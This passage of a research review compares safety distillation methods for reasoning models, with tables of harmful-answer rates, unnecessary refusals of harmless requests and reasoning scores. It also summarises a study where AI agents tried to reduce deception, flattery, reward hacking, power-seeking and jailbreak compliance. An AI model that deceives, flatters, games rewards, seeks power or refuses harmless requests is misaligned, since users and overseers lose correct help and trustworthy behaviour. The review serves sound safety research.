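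The method depends on an instruction that changes the teacher's behaviour. Fu and colleagues measured how often each of 30 candidate instructions turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. If a model answers 60 of 100 harmful requests unsafely, and an instruction makes 45 of those answers safe, the instruction's "flip rate" is 45%. In trials on three models, instructions with higher flip rates always led to safer students.

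The table compares OPSA with SFT on the SafeChain data and with ThinkSafe, which applies SFT to safe answers that the model wrote itself. All figures are percentages, averaged over five models of 0.6B to 8B parameters using the published scores.

| Training | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests | Average of five reasoning tests | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting models) | 54.1 | 0.7 | 68.3 | 87.6 | 67.1 |
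| SafeChain | 41.3 | 1.6 | 63.8 | 81.7 | 66.6 |
| ThinkSafe | 17.2 | 9.9 | 64.8 | 82.4 | 61.8 |
| OPSA | 12.5 | 7.0 | 67.9 | 84.0 | 70.5 |

OPSA made the models much safer and lowered their reasoning scores by only 0.4 points on average. However, MATH500 scores fell for all five models, by between 0.6 and 11.6 points, and higher code scores offset most of that loss in the average. Some of the gain in code may have little to do with distillation, because Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score also rose by about ten points after SafeChain.

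Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage over ThinkSafe to training on fresh answers. The two methods also differ in their instructions and in how much of the teacher's distribution they use, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the advantage. OPSA also didn't always lead to fewer unnecessary refusals. Qwen3-1.7B refused 11.9% of harmless requests after OPSA and 4.6% after ThinkSafe. OPSA still had the better overall safety score, because that score combines harmful answers and unnecessary refusals.

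*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) uses as its teacher a 1.7B model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. On-policy distillation gave an ordinary model of the same size much of the teacher's resistance to attacks and largely preserved the student's usefulness. Off-policy distillation from the same teacher worked less well, and sometimes worse than ordinary safety training.

### Is distillation better than reinforcement learning?

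Liu and colleagues compared SFT, GRPO and several forms of distillation on the same starting models. Each cell lists three percentages: the share of harmful requests the model handled safely, the share of harmless requests it refused, and its average score on four tests of mathematics, science and code.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.4 / 0.2 / 62.8 | 71.4 / 1.2 / 74.7 | 45.2 / 1.4 / 66.7 |
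| SFT (STAR-1) | 88.3 / 22.8 / 57.3 | 92.8 / 13.2 / 72.6 | 92.0 / 29.2 / 66.3 |
| GRPO | 83.7 / 13.4 / 60.0 | 95.1 / 7.4 / 71.9 | 85.4 / 8.2 / 65.7 |
| OPSA | 88.7 / 10.6 / 59.9 | 96.7 / 6.4 / 73.6 | 93.4 / 12.6 / 65.7 |
| EOPSA | 91.2 / 6.2 / 61.7 | 98.1 / 6.2 / 74.3 | 96.1 / 14.6 / 66.7 |

GRPO lowered reasoning scores by 0.9 to 2.8 points, far less than DirectRefusal had lowered those of s1.1-32B. OPSA lowered scores about as much as GRPO on two of the three models. On Qwen3-4B, its drop was 1.7 points smaller, mostly because GRPO did worse on one programming test. Distillation therefore had a clearer advantage in safety than in preserving reasoning.

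EOPSA, Liu and colleagues' own method, came closest to avoiding the loss. They observed that a safety instruction changes the teacher's style as well as its caution. About 8% of tokens carried 80% of the training signal, and roughly half of the signal in those tokens came from differences unrelated to safety, such as punctuation and word choice. EOPSA therefore trains only on tokens where the teacher turns towards caution, for example by preferring "But" where the student would have continued with "The". On Qwen3-1.7B, it trained on about 7 tokens per answer, compared with 654 for ordinary self-distillation.

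EOPSA also limits how much of an answer the student writes. Once the student is far into a harmful answer, even the cautious teacher often continues it, so the teacher's scores no longer train the student to be safe. EOPSA regularly checks how often the teacher can still steer an unfinished answer to safety, and picks the longest of three limits at which the teacher succeeds at least 75% of the time. The limit began at 128 tokens and rose to 1,024 after 50 steps.

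In tests on Qwen3-1.7B, choosing the tokens seemed to matter more than limiting the length. Choosing tokens alone raised safety from 83.5% to 89.2% and the reasoning average from 60.5% to 61.2%. Limiting the length alone raised safety to 86.1% and left reasoning unchanged. The differences in reasoning are small, though, and GPQA scores varied by several points between repeated runs. EOPSA also didn't solve the problem of unnecessary refusals, which rose from 1.4% to 14.6% on the 7B model.

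Some reinforcement learning and preference training methods explicitly protect ability. *SafeSteer* (2026), which proposes distillation focused on part of the answer, notes that these methods need extra reward models or carefully chosen general data. They may therefore take more work to develop rather than reduce performance.

### What automated researchers found

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a much wider range of methods. They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, concealed uncertainty and compliance with jailbreaks, in models of about 2B to 7B parameters. The agents could train a model for up to about 30 minutes per attempt and could not copy answers from a stronger model. For all ten problems, the best method also improved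 behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

About 74% of the 1,601 methods used text the target model wrote itself. Nearly all the methods for reducing flattery trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, while those for reducing power-seeking mostly used preference training such as DPO. The agents chose their methods freely, so the main results compare the best method with an untrained model. These results don't show whether distillation preserves more ability than reinforcement learning.

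The researchers rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. General knowledge scores held steady or improved for eight of the ten winning methods, and mathematics scores did so for seven. But the method targeting reward hacking lowered mathematics scores by 10 points. All ten methods lowered instruction-following scores, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of the problems, including deception and jailbreaks.

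These methods passed because each test had only 200 or 300 questions, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction following fell in all ten cases. Any one of these falls could be chance, but together they probably reflect a real loss. Safety refusals are unlikely to explain most of it, because the test's instructions are harmless, such as to use a particular format or length.
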